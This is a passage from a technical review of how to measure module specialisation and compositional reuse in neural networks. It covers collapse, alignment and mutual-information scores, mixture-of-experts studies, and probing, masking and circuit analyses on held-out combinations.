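Let $A_{rm}$ be the average activation of module $m$ on examples of rule $r$. The activation matrix $A$ has a row for each rule and a column for each module. Let $p(m)$ be the average activation of module $m$ over all examples. When the rules are equally common, $p(m)$ is the mean of column $m$. Lower is better for all five scores.

Two scores measure collapse, in which the network leaves some of its modules idle:

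$$C_A = \frac{R}{R-1} \sum_{m\,:\,p(m) < 1/R} \left(\frac{1}{R} - p(m)\right), \qquad C_W = 1 - R \min_m p(m).$$

$C_A$, or Collapse-Avg, adds up how far each underused module falls below an equal share of $1/R$. The factor in front makes the score 1 when only one module is used. $C_W$, or Collapse-Worst, measures only the shortfall of the least used module. If one of 32 modules is unused and the others take over its share, Collapse-Worst is 1 but Collapse-Avg is only 0.03.

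Alignment compares the activation matrix with a permutation matrix, which has a single one in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Such a matrix describes perfect specialisation, and since the numbering of the modules is arbitrary, the score uses the closest one:

$$s_d = \min_{P \in S_R} d(A, P).$$

Here $S_R$ is the set of all permutation matrices of size $R$, and $d$ is the normalised sum of the absolute differences between entries. The paper does not specify the normalisation, but dividing by $2R$, the largest possible distance, keeps the score between 0 and 1. If the permutation assigns module $\pi(r)$ to rule $r$, the row for that rule contributes $2(1 - A_{r\pi(r)})$ to the sum, so Alignment is 1 minus the average activation of the rules' assigned modules, under the best assignment. The number of possible assignments grows from 24 with four rules to more than $10^{35}$ with 32.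 The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for matching two sets with the smallest total distance, finds the best assignment without trying them all.

Inverse Mutual Information measures how much the active module reveals about the rule:

$$S_{IMI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\log R} \sum_{m,r} p(m,r) \log \frac{p(m,r)}{p(m)\,p(r)} .$$

The sum is the mutual information between module and rule. It is $\log R$ if the module identifies the rule with certainty and 0 if the two are independent.

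Adaptation asks whether the use of the modules follows the rules when some rules become more common than others. The tester draws many sets of rule frequencies at random, measures how much the network uses each module under each set, sorts both lists, and averages the total difference:

$$S_A = \mathbb{E}\big[\, |p_{(1)} - q_{(1)}| + \dots + |p_{(R)} - q_{(R)}| \,\big],$$

where $p_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest rule frequency, $q_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest module activation, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the draws. Suppose one draw gives four rules the frequencies 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Perfect specialisation reproduces these numbers, so the difference is 0. Uniform activations stay at 0.25 each, for a difference of 0.4.

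### Scores for three activation matrices

Take three networks with four rules and four modules:

$$
A_{\text{perfect}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad
A_{\text{uniform}} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14\\ \tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14\\ \tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14\\ \tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14 \end{pmatrix}, \quad
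A_{\text{shared}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&0&1\\0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

In the shared matrix, module 3 never activates and module 4 serves both rule 3 and rule 4. Mittal and colleagues use the same pattern to illustrate collapse.

| Matrix | Collapse-Avg | Collapse-Worst | Alignment | Inverse Mutual Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
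| Shared | 0.33 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For the shared matrix, the average activations are 1/4, 1/4, 0 and 1/2. Only module 3 falls below its fair share, by 1/4, so Collapse-Avg is $\frac{4}{3} \times \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{3}$. Collapse-Worst is $1 - 4 \times 0 = 1$. The best assignment matches three of the four rules to a module that is active for them and the last rule to the idle module, so Alignment is $1 - \frac{3}{4} = \frac{1}{4}$. For the mutual information score, identifying one of four equally common rules takes 2 bits. Half the time, module 1 or 2 is active, which identifies the rule and provides all 2 bits. The other half, module 4 is active, which leaves two possible rules and provides 1 bit. The average is 1.5 bits out of 2, so the score is $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$.

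The table shows that the collapse scores are not enough, because they are 0 for the uniform network, which does not specialise at all. Alignment and Inverse Mutual Information rank these three networks sensibly, but they do not distinguish the uniform network from one that sends every rule to module 1. Both have an Alignment of 0.75 and an Inverse Mutual Information of 1, although the first spreads its work evenly and the second leaves three modules idle. Only the collapse scores differ, since they are both 1 for the second network.

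Alignment and Inverse Mutual Information can also diverge. If every rule puts 70% of its activation on its own module and 10% on each of the others, Alignment is a fairly good 0.30, but Inverse Mutual Information is 0.68, because even a little activation on the wrong modules makes it much harder to infer the rule from the module.

### Results from 20,000 models

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models, using five network sizes and between 2 and 32 rules. For each setting they drew five sets of rules, which they call tasks, and trained models from five random seeds on each, so that no comparison depends on one lucky draw. Every training step used new examples, so a model couldn't succeed by memorising them.

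Supplied routing had the best result in 61.4% of the comparisons, routing by label only in 20.5%, the monolithic network in 10.8% and learned routing in 7.3%. When only the last two were compared, learned routing beat the monolithic network 59.6% of the time. These counts don't measure the size of a win, and the losses show that learned routing's lead over the monolithic network was often small. When there were only a few rules, the monolithic network did about as well and sometimes better. Supplied routing had its clearest advantage when there were many rules.

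Networks with learned routing also specialised better than a baseline with random activations, but their specialisation scores were far from perfect. They suffered from collapse, which the random baseline avoids by using all modules equally. Both problems grew with the number of rules. Part of the increase in Alignment comes from its formula, because uniform activations score $1 - 1/R$, which rises from 0.5 with two rules to 0.97 with 32. Inverse Mutual Information also got worse, even though uniform activations score 1 on it regardless of the number of rules.

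Routing by label alone led to less collapse than fully learned routing but only slightly better specialisation, so the router's access to the two numbers is not the main obstacle to specialisation. A network that chooses its modules from the label alone needs only a table with $R$ entries, but it usually fails to find the right table. Presumably this is because it has to learn the table while the modules are still changing, which is also how the compositional attention paper explained its failed run.

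Supplied routing guarantees that the modules end up specialised, but it also makes training easier from the first step, since each module only ever has to learn one rule. Either effect could explain the better performance. Comparing seeds of the same model with learned routing, some of which specialise better than others, would separate the two effects more cleanly.

### Where the scores stop working

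The scores assume equally common rules and as many modules as rules, and they are misleading when either condition fails. Suppose half of all examples follow rule 1 and the other three rules share the rest equally. A perfectly specialised network then uses three of its modules a sixth of the time each, and its Collapse-Avg is $\frac{4}{3} \times 3 \times \left(\frac{1}{4} - \frac{1}{6}\right) = \frac{1}{3}$, the same as for the shared matrix with its idle module. Or suppose a network has eight modules for four rules, and each rule uses two modules of its own. Alignment has no meaning because the matrix is not square. Inverse Mutual Information is 0 with a divisor of $\log 4$ but 0.33 with a divisor of $\log 8$, so the result depends on a choice that does not arise in the original definition.

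The activation matrix is also an average over examples. Like the averaged plots for contextual retrieval, it therefore can't distinguish a network that blends two modules on every example from one that switches between them.

For this report, the main limitation is the choice of test. Mittal and colleagues tested their networks out of distribution by doubling the variance of the inputs or changing the length of the sequences. The attention networks, for example, were trained on sequences of 10 objects and tested on up to 30. Neither change creates a new combination of rules, and the researchers note that the results often closely followed those on ordinary test data. They name tests with withheld combinations of rules as future work. In the recurrent version, many test sequences probably do contain an order of rules that never appeared in training, but only by chance.

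In the simplest version, each example follows one rule, so there are no combinations to hold out. To create some, let one label $a$ select the first coefficient and another label $b$ select the second, so that $y = \alpha_a x_1 + \beta_b x_2$. Four values for each label give sixteen pairs, and a researcher could hold out the diagonal, as in the grid of colours and shapes. If the researcher counted each pair as a rule, a network with twelve modules, one for each trained pair, would get a perfect 0 on every score. But it would be a lookup table with no module for a held-out pair. Good specialisation supports a claim of recomposition only if the modules specialise in the components, here the separate values of $a$ and $b$.

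### Experts in recent language models

Many large language models now contain modules of this kind. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of them. Nobody knows the true rules of natural text, so researchers usually use languages or subject areas as substitutes.

*MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the design with known rules. It uses Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, such as Korean and Hebrew. The model has 32 experts and uses four per token, so each language can have four of its own. The paper measures specialisation by routing purity, which is the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over the experts. It measures collapse by expert utilisation, $\sum_i \min(f_i,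 1/E)$, where $E$ is the number of experts and $f_i$ is the share of tokens that expert $i$ receives. Removing the factor in front of Collapse-Avg and subtracting the result from 1 gives the same score, so the shared matrix would get 0.75.

Supplied routing helps when the labels match the real parts of the task, which is guaranteed for synthetic rules but not for text. When Falke and colleagues sent every token to the experts for its language, the model had the worst loss of all the versions they compared. This does not contradict the earlier result, because digits, punctuation and names appear in all eight languages, so language is the wrong label for them. Falke and colleagues then fixed the routing only for the half of the tokens that a classifier could most confidently assign to a language, and let the router place the rest. This model beat every version with fully learned routing.

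Even correct labels do not always reduce a model's error. *More Experts, Worse Dynamics* (2026) describes a sequence model with four experts whose router received the true type of each signal during training. Its error fell on chaotic signals but rose on oscillations and noise, and overall it did worse than a model with a single expert. The model apparently used only two distinct experts for the three types of signal, so the labels may not have produced full specialisation.

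Better scores go with better performance on ordinary test data in some studies but not in others. Across 98 training configurations, Falke and colleagues found that models with a better balance of purity and utilisation also had a clearly lower loss on new text in the same eight languages. Both depended mainly on how many texts were pooled when balancing the load across experts during training. Balancing within a single text forces closely related tokens to go to different experts.

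Two other results show that specialisation can be unnecessary. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) adds a training penalty that pushes each task towards a particular expert. This made the match between tasks and experts much clearer, but accuracy stayed about the same. The rules are known exactly in *Sparsity Moves Computation* (Smithline and Mascioli, 2026), where small transformers with four experts add 7 to a three-digit number. Each output digit requires one of three operations: adding 7, adding a carried 1, or copying. The networks got every digit right whether their router was learned or kept its random starting weights throughout training.

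The same experiment shows a limitation of all scores based on activations. With the entire expert layer removed, the networks with learned routing still got 44% of the digits right, compared with 12% for an ordinary transformer without its corresponding layer. Attention had learned to do part of the task, and a score computed only from the experts can't measure that.

Some newer scores have the same problems that the four-by-four matrices make visible. *DBES* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures specialisation by how far a model's use of its experts on one subject departs from an even spread. A network that sends every subject to the same expert would get the highest possible score, so Wang and colleagues also report isolation, which compares the use of experts between subjects and would be 0 for such a network. On medical text, one Qwen3 model scored 0.90 on specialisation and 0.57 on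 isolation, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.31 on both. Wang and colleagues call specialisation "necessary but not sufficient" for good performance, but DeepSeek-R1 was a very capable model when it came out, and its low scores are hard to reconcile with "necessary".

Mutual information needs its own baseline, because a finite sample gives a value above zero even when experts and subjects are unrelated. *Multi-level context Modeling for consistent expert selection in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) shuffles the expert assignments at random and reports only the excess over the shuffled value. For four routing methods, the excess ranged from 0.0006 to 0.1428 on a normalised scale. The lowest figure indicates practically no specialisation by meaning, which the raw value might have hidden.

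Mutual information also needs to be compared with its maximum. *Elastic MoE* (2025) reports that a new training method raised the mutual information between experts and three subject areas by a third, from 0.0473 to 0.0630. If the three areas were equally common, the maximum would be $\log 3$, or about 1.10 in natural units. The improved model would then have an Inverse Mutual Information of about 0.94, which is almost no specialisation by the standard of the toy task.

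One reason for such low values may be that experts in large models specialise, but not by subject. *RouterInterp* (2026) groups the features of the text that predict when an expert becomes active. In OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, each expert responded to about eleven separate groups on average. An expert that handles eleven narrow and unrelated topics would look unspecialised in a matrix of experts and broad subjects. In a model with 218 billion parameters, *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) switched off groups of experts that the router favoured for a language or skill. Of six groups, only the one for Arabic, when switched off, reliably harmed performance in its own area and largely spared the others. How heavily the router used an expert did not predict how important or selective it was.

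### Specialisation and held-out combinations

None of these language-model results comes from a test with held-out combinations, so they can't show whether specialised experts help a model recombine what it has learned. There is also a theoretical reason not to assume they do. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model whose experts can each output only a constant can still approximate any bounded continuous function, if it has enough experts and the router picks a few for each input. Such a model divides the inputs into small regions and stores an answer for each. Its experts are highly specialised in regions of the input, but the model has no useful answer for a region without training examples.

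Modules can help with new combinations when they match the structure of the task. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) compares three networks on a bell-shaped function of two numbers. One has a separate module for each number, and the other two mix the numbers from the start. Only the modular network generalised to a region of inputs absent from training. Each of its modules had learned a quadratic function of its number, which is the correct component for a bell-shaped curve. But the researchers decided which module received which number, so the network did not have to learn the routing.

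The most relevant evidence on learned routing comes from robots. In *Emergent Compositional Skills in Mixture-of-Experts VLAs*, Shah, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026) trained a robot controller whose router picks one expert for each short stretch of movement. Some experts took on reusable skills. For example, once the robot had grasped an object, one expert carried it to its destination, whether that was a stove or a microwave. Others mainly served a single task, and six of the sixteen were hardly used. Overall, the controller performed only as well as an ordinary controller without experts.

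Shah and colleagues then overrode the router by hand. In one task, they selected a grasping expert that the router had never used there, and the robot performed the grasp. In another case, the robot succeeded when they chose the grasping expert again after a failed attempt. They conclude that their router "failed to recover compositional generalization", while manual routing combined the skills better. This fits the results on synthetic rules, where networks with supplied routing did best and learned routing was the main weakness. However, the robot evidence consists of a few selected examples without success rates, and a person who picks the right expert after watching a failure has information the router lacked.

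## Testing for reuse inside an ordinary network

Shah and colleagues could override their robot controller by hand because it had separate experts to choose from. Most networks have no labelled modules. If such a network reuses what it learned from red squares when given a red circle, the weights responsible may be anywhere, mixed with weights used for other things. Researchers have to infer the reuse from the hidden activations, or from how the answers change when they alter part of the network.

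### Activity, probes and interventions

Two invented networks for the grid of colours and shapes show how strong each kind of evidence is. Both name all twelve trained cells correctly. The memorising network has one unit for each trained cell (a unit computes one hidden activation). Each unit outputs 1 for its own cell and 0 for all others, and triggers both words of the stored answer. The recomposing network has four colour units and four shape units, and each triggers a single word.

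The weakest evidence is activity that differs between components. The recomposing network has a unit that responds only to red pictures. But the memorising network's red-square unit is also more active for red, averaging 1/3 over the trained red cells and 0 over the other trained cells. A difference in activity is therefore consistent with both networks. It also doesn't show that the unit affects the network's answer, because later layers may not use its output.

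Better evidence comes from a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to identify a component from the hidden activations. Most probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and pick the answer with the highest sum. In the memorising network, a linear probe can identify the colour of every trained cell by adding up the three units for red cells, the three for blue cells, and so on. The network itself never computes these sums and makes no separate use of the colour information.

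The best evidence comes from an intervention, in which the researcher changes or removes part of the network and checks whether the answers depend on it. Suppose they find the part that the network needs to answer "red" for red squares, remove it, and then test other red shapes:

| Check | Memorising network | Recomposing network |
|---|---|---|
| Some unit is more active for red than for other colours | Yes | Yes |
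| A linear probe names the colour in trained cells | 100% | 100% |
| The same probe names the colour in held-out cells | 25% | 100% |
| Red triangles after the removal | Both words still right | "Red" lost, "triangle" still right |

Only the last row tests what the network does with colour, and the choice of test pictures matters. Removing all three red-cell units from the memorising network would also break its answers for red pictures and spare the other colours, so the network would seem to have a separate part for red. The researcher would catch this mistake only by scoring the colour and shape words separately, because the shape words disappear as well.

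Researchers call the removal of a part ablation, and they usually do it by setting the part's activations to zero or to their average over many examples. In activation patching, they instead copy activations from one run of the network into another. For example, they could run the recomposing network on a red square but copy in the colour units' activations from a blue circle. The answer should then be "blue square". Researchers can predict this particular wrong answer, whereas an ablation may cause errors merely by damaging the network. They have also used patching to trace how a transformer joins two invented facts.

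If removing a part has no effect, the result is hard to interpret too, because another part may do the same job. A large effect means little until the researcher compares it with the effect of removing other parts of the same size.

### Why probes need control tasks

A probe learns from examples, so it may learn the task by itself. Given enough activations, it can memorize the right answer for each item. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. The researcher gives each item a random label, keeps that label fixed, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The network cannot have encoded random labels, so any accuracy on this task must come from the probe's own training. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

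The twelve trained cells can be divided into two groups in $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ ways. A linear probe can learn every one of these divisions on the invented memorising network, so its success with colours is not evidence that the network represents colour in any special way. On the invented recomposing network, it can learn 1,862 of them, or 45%. That is still a large share, so a real control would need a larger grid.

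A selective probe can still find information that the network does not use. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2025) reports that Yao and Koller found this in an earlier probing study of networks that translate sentences into logical formulas. The encoder, which reads the sentence, contained the linguistic information needed for new sentence structures, but the decoder, which writes the formula, did not use it. Abramov's retrained output layer was in effect also a probe. It gave the right label for most held-out cells, although the original network had labeled none of them correctly. The same caution applies when researchers use probes to see how clearly growing networks encode the parts of a task.

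### Learning a mask for one function

To intervene, a researcher needs to know which weights to remove. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, find them by training a mask, a list with a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each to remove. They train the network on the whole task, freeze its weights, and then train only the mask on examples of a single function. The weights that remain are enough to perform that function.

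Zeros and ones have no slope for training to follow, so each weight $w_i$ gets an adjustable number $l_i$ that sets its chance of survival:

$$P(b_i = 1) = \sigma(l_i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-l_i}} .$$

Here $b_i$ is the mask's entry for the weight. All the chances start at 0.9. At each step, the method draws random masks from these chances, multiplies every weight by its entry, and measures the loss on the chosen function. When it computes how to adjust $l_i$, it treats the hard choice between 0 and 1 as if it were a smooth one. Training minimises

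$$L_{\text{function}}(w \odot b) + \alpha \sum_i l_i ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The second term pushes every $l_i$ down, so a weight survives only if the function needs it enough to push back. At the end, the mask keeps the weights whose chance is above one half. A weight with $l_i = 3$ has a chance of 0.95 and stays, and one with $l_i = -3$ has a chance of 0.05 and goes.

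The mask's entries have to be 0 or 1 because fractions would rescale the weights, and the mask could then build a new function instead of revealing one the network already has. If the penalty $\alpha$ is too low, the mask keeps idle weights and different functions seem to share more weights than they do, while too high a penalty removes weights that the function needs. Csordás and colleagues therefore train a mask on the whole task first and raise $\alpha$ until performance starts to drop, then lower it slightly.

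The test for specialisation uses one network that adds or multiplies two two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Both operations use the same input and output units, and an extra input selects the operation. If the operations have separate weights, the mask for addition should leave a network that can add but not multiply. With that mask, a feedforward network, which passes activations through its layers once, scored 100% on addition and 0% on multiplication. With the mask for multiplication, it scored 1% on addition and 100% on multiplication.

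The opposite test removes the weights in a mask and keeps all the others. The feedforward network scored 13% on addition and 69% on multiplication without its addition weights, as expected if the operations use partly separate weights. It scored 20% on addition and 17% on multiplication without its multiplication weights, which were almost four times as numerous. In a recurrent network, removing either set left both operations at 6% or less. So each operation had some weights of its own, but both also depended on shared weights, especially in the input and output layers.

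### The same sum in two places

Specialisation says nothing about reuse, since a network could have separate weights for addition and still learn addition again wherever it needs it. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a second task, in which a network receives four numbers and must output $a + b$ and $c + d$. The sums have separate input and output units, but the operation and the range of numbers are identical. A network that reuses its parts could route both pairs through one adder. (The feedforward network received one pair at a time, since it could not use the same weights for two sums at once.)

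The table shows the accuracy on each sum when only some of the weights remain. Guessing would score 1%.

| Weights kept | Feedforward, $a+b$ | Feedforward, $c+d$ | Recurrent, $a+b$ | Recurrent, $c+d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask for $a+b$ | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| All but the mask for $a+b$ | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| Mask for $c+d$ | 1% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| All but the mask for $c+d$ | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

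The networks had learned the same operation twice. Removing everything that the first sum needed hardly affected the second.

To check whether the method can detect shared weights, Csordás and colleagues took a trained feedforward network and copied the input and output weights of one pair to the other, so that nothing in the hidden layers' input distinguished the pairs. The masks for the two sums then overlapped almost completely in the hidden layers. The researchers also tested whether the first and last layers alone could produce the pattern in the table, since the two sums have no connections in common there. They kept all the connections that either sum needed in those layers and removed only the hidden weights for $a+b$. The pattern persisted in the recurrent network, which scored 16% on $a+b$ and 97% on $c+d$. The separation was less clean in the feedforward network, which scored 7%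 and 62%.

The networks still scored about 90% on both sums when they lost only the hidden weights for one sum and kept their first and last layers intact, so the hidden layers must have contained spare routes. A mask therefore finds one set of weights that is enough for a function, but that set may leave out other weights the network normally uses for it.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks relearn functions because routing is hard for them. To reuse an adder, a network has to bring the second pair of numbers into the same form as the first, deliver it to the same place, and send the result elsewhere. Ordinary weights have to move the numbers and transform them at the same time. Whether two functions shared weights depended more on where their inputs and outputs were than on how similar the functions were. Learned routing was also the weak point in the networks with explicit modules.

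Their SCAN experiment comes closest to a test on held-out combinations. SCAN is a set of commands, such as "jump twice", that a network translates into sequences of moves. They first trained networks on examples of all kinds, so that the weights could handle every combination. Then they trained a mask on a restricted set, for instance one in which "jump" occurs only by itself, and tested the masked network on the remaining commands. If the network used the same weights for both sets, it should still have handled the remaining commands with the mask applied. Instead, its accuracy fell sharply. On the "jump" split, the mask for the recurrent network had removed almost half of the output weights for the jump move.

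Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks had special weights for particular combinations. That is likely, but the penalty also removes any weight that the restricted set doesn't need. A general rule for "jump" might use more weights than the word alone needs, and the mask would then remove part of the rule. The masked networks still scored better than networks trained only on the restricted sets.

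### Separate parts for the halves of one rule

Two sums side by side do not depend on each other. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for separate parts in networks trained on tasks where the answer depends on two components at once. In one task, the network sees four pictures with two shapes each and must pick the odd one out. In three, one shape is inside the other and touches it, while the fourth breaks this rule. A network could judge "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the results, or it could compare each picture with a stored pattern for the whole rule.

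To find the weights for "inside", Lepori and colleagues froze the trained network and trained a mask on a version of the task in which only "inside" matters and the shapes may or may not touch. A penalty again kept the mask small. They then used two sets of test pictures. In the first set, the odd picture has touching shapes, neither inside the other. In the second, the odd picture has one shape inside the other without touching it. If the network has a separate part for "inside", that part alone should do well on the first set and badly on the second, and the network without it should do the opposite. If the network has fused the two judgements, removing the part should hurt performance equally on both sets.

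The tests covered three rules about pictures and two about grammar, such as the agreement between a subject and its verb. Two image networks, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, learned the picture rules, and a small language model, BERT-Small, learned the grammar rules, which gave sixteen pairs of a network and a component to analyse. Each task had three training runs, with three masks per run and component. In all sixteen pairs, the isolated part did significantly better on its own component than on the other. But removing that part had a significantly different effect on the two components in only eight pairs.

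The most important control used untrained networks with random weights. Training a mask on these also produced parts that handled one component and not the other. For ResNet50, the parts found in trained networks were not significantly more selective than those found in random ones. Training a mask with millions of entries can evidently create a function from random weights, much as a strong probe can learn a task by itself, so the isolated part is poor evidence of what the network learned.

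The removals were more informative. In random image networks, they reduced accuracy to chance on both sets of pictures. In random language models, they often harmed the wrong component. Trained networks differed significantly from random ones in seven of ten comparisons. The three exceptions were "number of shapes" in a rule that combined it with "touching", and both halves of the rule that combined "inside" and "touching". So for the rule that Lepori and colleagues use to explain their method, the evidence of separate parts in ResNet50 is no better than in an untrained network.

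Even the seven successes may be somewhat overstated. For each trained network and component, the researchers tried 24 settings of the mask training and kept the one that found the subnetwork whose removal made the largest difference in the expected direction on separate validation examples. They reused these settings for the random networks. A stricter control would have searched for the best settings for the random networks too.

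These experiments did not test held-out combinations. The networks had already seen every kind of rule-breaking picture in training, and each network learned only one rule, so none had to reuse a part for "inside" in a second rule. Lepori and colleagues show that some networks use separate parts for the two halves of a familiar rule. Csordás and colleagues had also found partly separate weights for different functions, but their evidence against reuse comes from a kind of test that Lepori and colleagues did not run.

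### Layer statistics on new combinations of rules

Four more recent studies of transformers do test new combinations, though the evidence from inside the networks varies in strength. In *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, Liu (2025) generates sequences by starting from one symbol and repeatedly replacing symbols according to rules, which gives every sequence a tree structure. One test uses new combinations of the rules from training, and another also changes how often the rules occur. Liu scores each layer by how much its attention varies with the symbols' positions in the tree.

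In a six-layer transformer that reads from left to right, the second layer scored highest on new combinations (0.49), and the first layer scored 0.24. When the rule frequencies changed as well, the first layer's score rose to 0.51 and the second's fell to 0.11. In a transformer that reads the whole sequence at once, the last layer scored highest in both tests (0.52 and 0.51). Liu concludes that specialised layers help a model recombine rules.

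These are differences in activity, the weakest grade of evidence. A layer's attention may vary with the tree even if the answer doesn't depend on that attention, and a high score in two tests does not mean that the layer does the same thing in both. In the left-to-right model, a different layer scored highest in each test. Liu also takes the two models' matching scores of 0.51 as a sign that they performed equally well, but the scores measure attention, not accuracy. The study did not show that the same part of a model handles both trained and held-out combinations, and Liu acknowledges that a causal claim would require interventions.

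### Erasing grammar from a translation model

Kumon and Yanaka did intervene, on transformers they trained from scratch to translate English into Japanese or into logical formulas. In one of their train-test splits, phrases such as "on the table" modify only direct objects in training ("gave the pen on the table to Liam") but modify indirect objects in the test ("gave the girl in the room a hat"). The models got 47% of the new sentences right when translating into Japanese and 55% when translating into formulas.

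They then trained masks to find a better subnetwork inside each model, and these subnetworks scored 91% on both tasks. This shows that each model contained suitable weights that the whole model did not use well. However, the masks had learned from half of the new sentences, so the 91% is not a score on held-out combinations in the usual sense.

To find out what the subnetworks relied on, Kumon and Yanaka erased grammatical information from the activations. Their method changes the activations at each layer just enough that no linear probe can predict the chosen labels better than a constant guess. As a check, they tested how well a probe could still translate single content words. For the whole model, accuracy fell from 90% to 89% after they removed the information about phrase boundaries, so the method had mostly preserved information unrelated to grammar.

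Without any information about phrase boundaries, the subnetworks got almost none of the new sentences right. Accuracy fell much less when the researchers removed only the boundary information for phrases that modify indirect objects. They had expected it to drop to zero in a model that builds its answer from the grammar, so they concluded that the subnetworks partly use some other method. That conclusion is open to doubt, because a model that treats all modified nouns alike would need no special information about indirect objects, and might still have enough general information about phrase boundaries after such a narrow removal.

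The translation subnetwork also got 99.8% of ordinary test sentences right, so one subnetwork handled both old and new structures. But it contained more than half of the model's weights, and different weights within it may have handled the two kinds of sentence. The study shows that the models use grammatical information on new combinations, but it does not identify a shared part that processes this information in both kinds of sentence.

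### A circuit that works with positions

In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) traced the whole path from question to answer in a small transformer. Each example is a puzzle with its own symbol definitions. In one such puzzle, A means red, B means blue, D means pink, and "B S D" gives "pink blue pink". The model must then work out what "A S B" gives. The function S outputs the meaning of the third symbol, then the first, then the third again, so the answer is "blue red blue". After training on 10,000 puzzles, the model solved 94% of 2,000 new ones, which could reuse single definitions from training but never a complete set.

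Tang and colleagues found a group of attention heads, or circuit, that solves the puzzle in three steps:

1. Some heads label each colour in the worked example with the position of its symbol. "Pink blue pink" becomes 3, 1, 3.
2. Other heads label the colours in the definitions with the positions of their symbols in the question. Red gets 1 and blue gets 3.
3. An output head goes through 3, 1, 3 and picks the colour with the matching label each time.

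They found these heads with path patching, a form of activation patching that tracks one head's influence on another while leaving other connections unchanged. If several heads supply the same information, removing one has no effect, so the researchers removed all but one and checked whether that one was enough. If a later head needs two different pieces of information, no single head is enough, so the researchers removed one head at a time instead. Removing any one head from the whole model did little harm, so that test alone would not have revealed the circuit.

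The most convincing test was to swap the position labels of A and B. If the output head matches positions, the swap should make it pick blue instead of red, and red instead of blue. The head's attention shifted as predicted, and the model's accuracy fell from 94% to 76%. Randomly shuffling the labels did not produce the same shift. The swap changed only some answers because other heads partly performed the same function.

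Probes could not identify the function from any of the activations. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model does not represent the function S itself and only follows the positions in its worked example. That method failed when the function symbol came first, as in "S A B", and accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

The circuit clearly operates on new puzzles. Tang and colleagues did not compare it with the circuit on training puzzles, so they did not show directly that the same heads serve both. They very likely do, since the heads work with positions whatever the symbols mean. However, the definitions are given in each puzzle, not stored in the weights. The model reuses a general procedure for following definitions, whereas a network has to learn the red of the grid in training.

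### One adder for numbers and variables

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) provide the most direct evidence that a network uses the same part for trained and held-out combinations. They trained a transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. The numbers may appear directly, as in "17 + 32", or through variables, as in "b = 17, b + 32". They removed about 30% of the $59^2 = 3{,}481$ pairs of numbers from training in every form, so if "1 + 3" was missing, "c = 1, c + 3" was too. They also let some variables appear in only one of the two positions in the sum during training. The trained model was correct on 99.4% of the held-out pairs and 99.6% of the sums with variables in new positions.

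The model has two attention layers with one head each. Only the second is followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the activations at each position separately. Attention replaces any variables with their numbers before the activations reach the MLP. The MLP's input was nearly the same for "b = 3, b + 4" as for "3 + 4", and was close to the sum of two fixed contributions, one for each number. Linear probes could recover the answer from the activations after the MLP but not before it, so the addition happens inside the MLP.

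Exoo and colleagues then ran this part alone. They computed

$$W_U\, \text{MLP}_2\big(OV_2(m) + OV_2(n)\big)$$

for every pair of numbers $m$ and $n$, where $OV_2$ is what the second attention layer passes on about a number and $W_U$ turns the result into scores for the possible answers. It was right for 99.94% of the pairs, which means that it failed on only about two. Roughly 1,000 of the pairs never occurred in training, so the same weights must add trained and held-out pairs correctly. Because the MLP receives nearly the same input in both cases, they also serve numbers and variables alike.

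Running a part alone shows that it is sufficient. Showing that the full model needs it would normally require removing it, but here the design leaves few alternatives to that part, because the model has a single MLP and produces every answer at the same position. Csordás and colleagues gave their two sums separate inputs and outputs, and their networks learned addition twice. Because the designs differ in this way, the two results are compatible. A transformer with several MLPs would be a more demanding test of reuse, since it could learn one adder for numbers and another for variables.

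Routing was again the harder part to learn. The model could add plain numbers within about 5,000 training steps, and soon afterwards it learned to look up most variables. But until about step 14,500 it failed completely when the variable b was the second number in the sum, a placement missing from its training data. The adder already worked, but the attention layers did not yet deliver b's value to it. Exoo and colleagues analysed the inside of only this run in detail. In a second run, a similar delay affected a different variable, k, when it was the first number in the sum.

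## Combinations of attributes and of task parts

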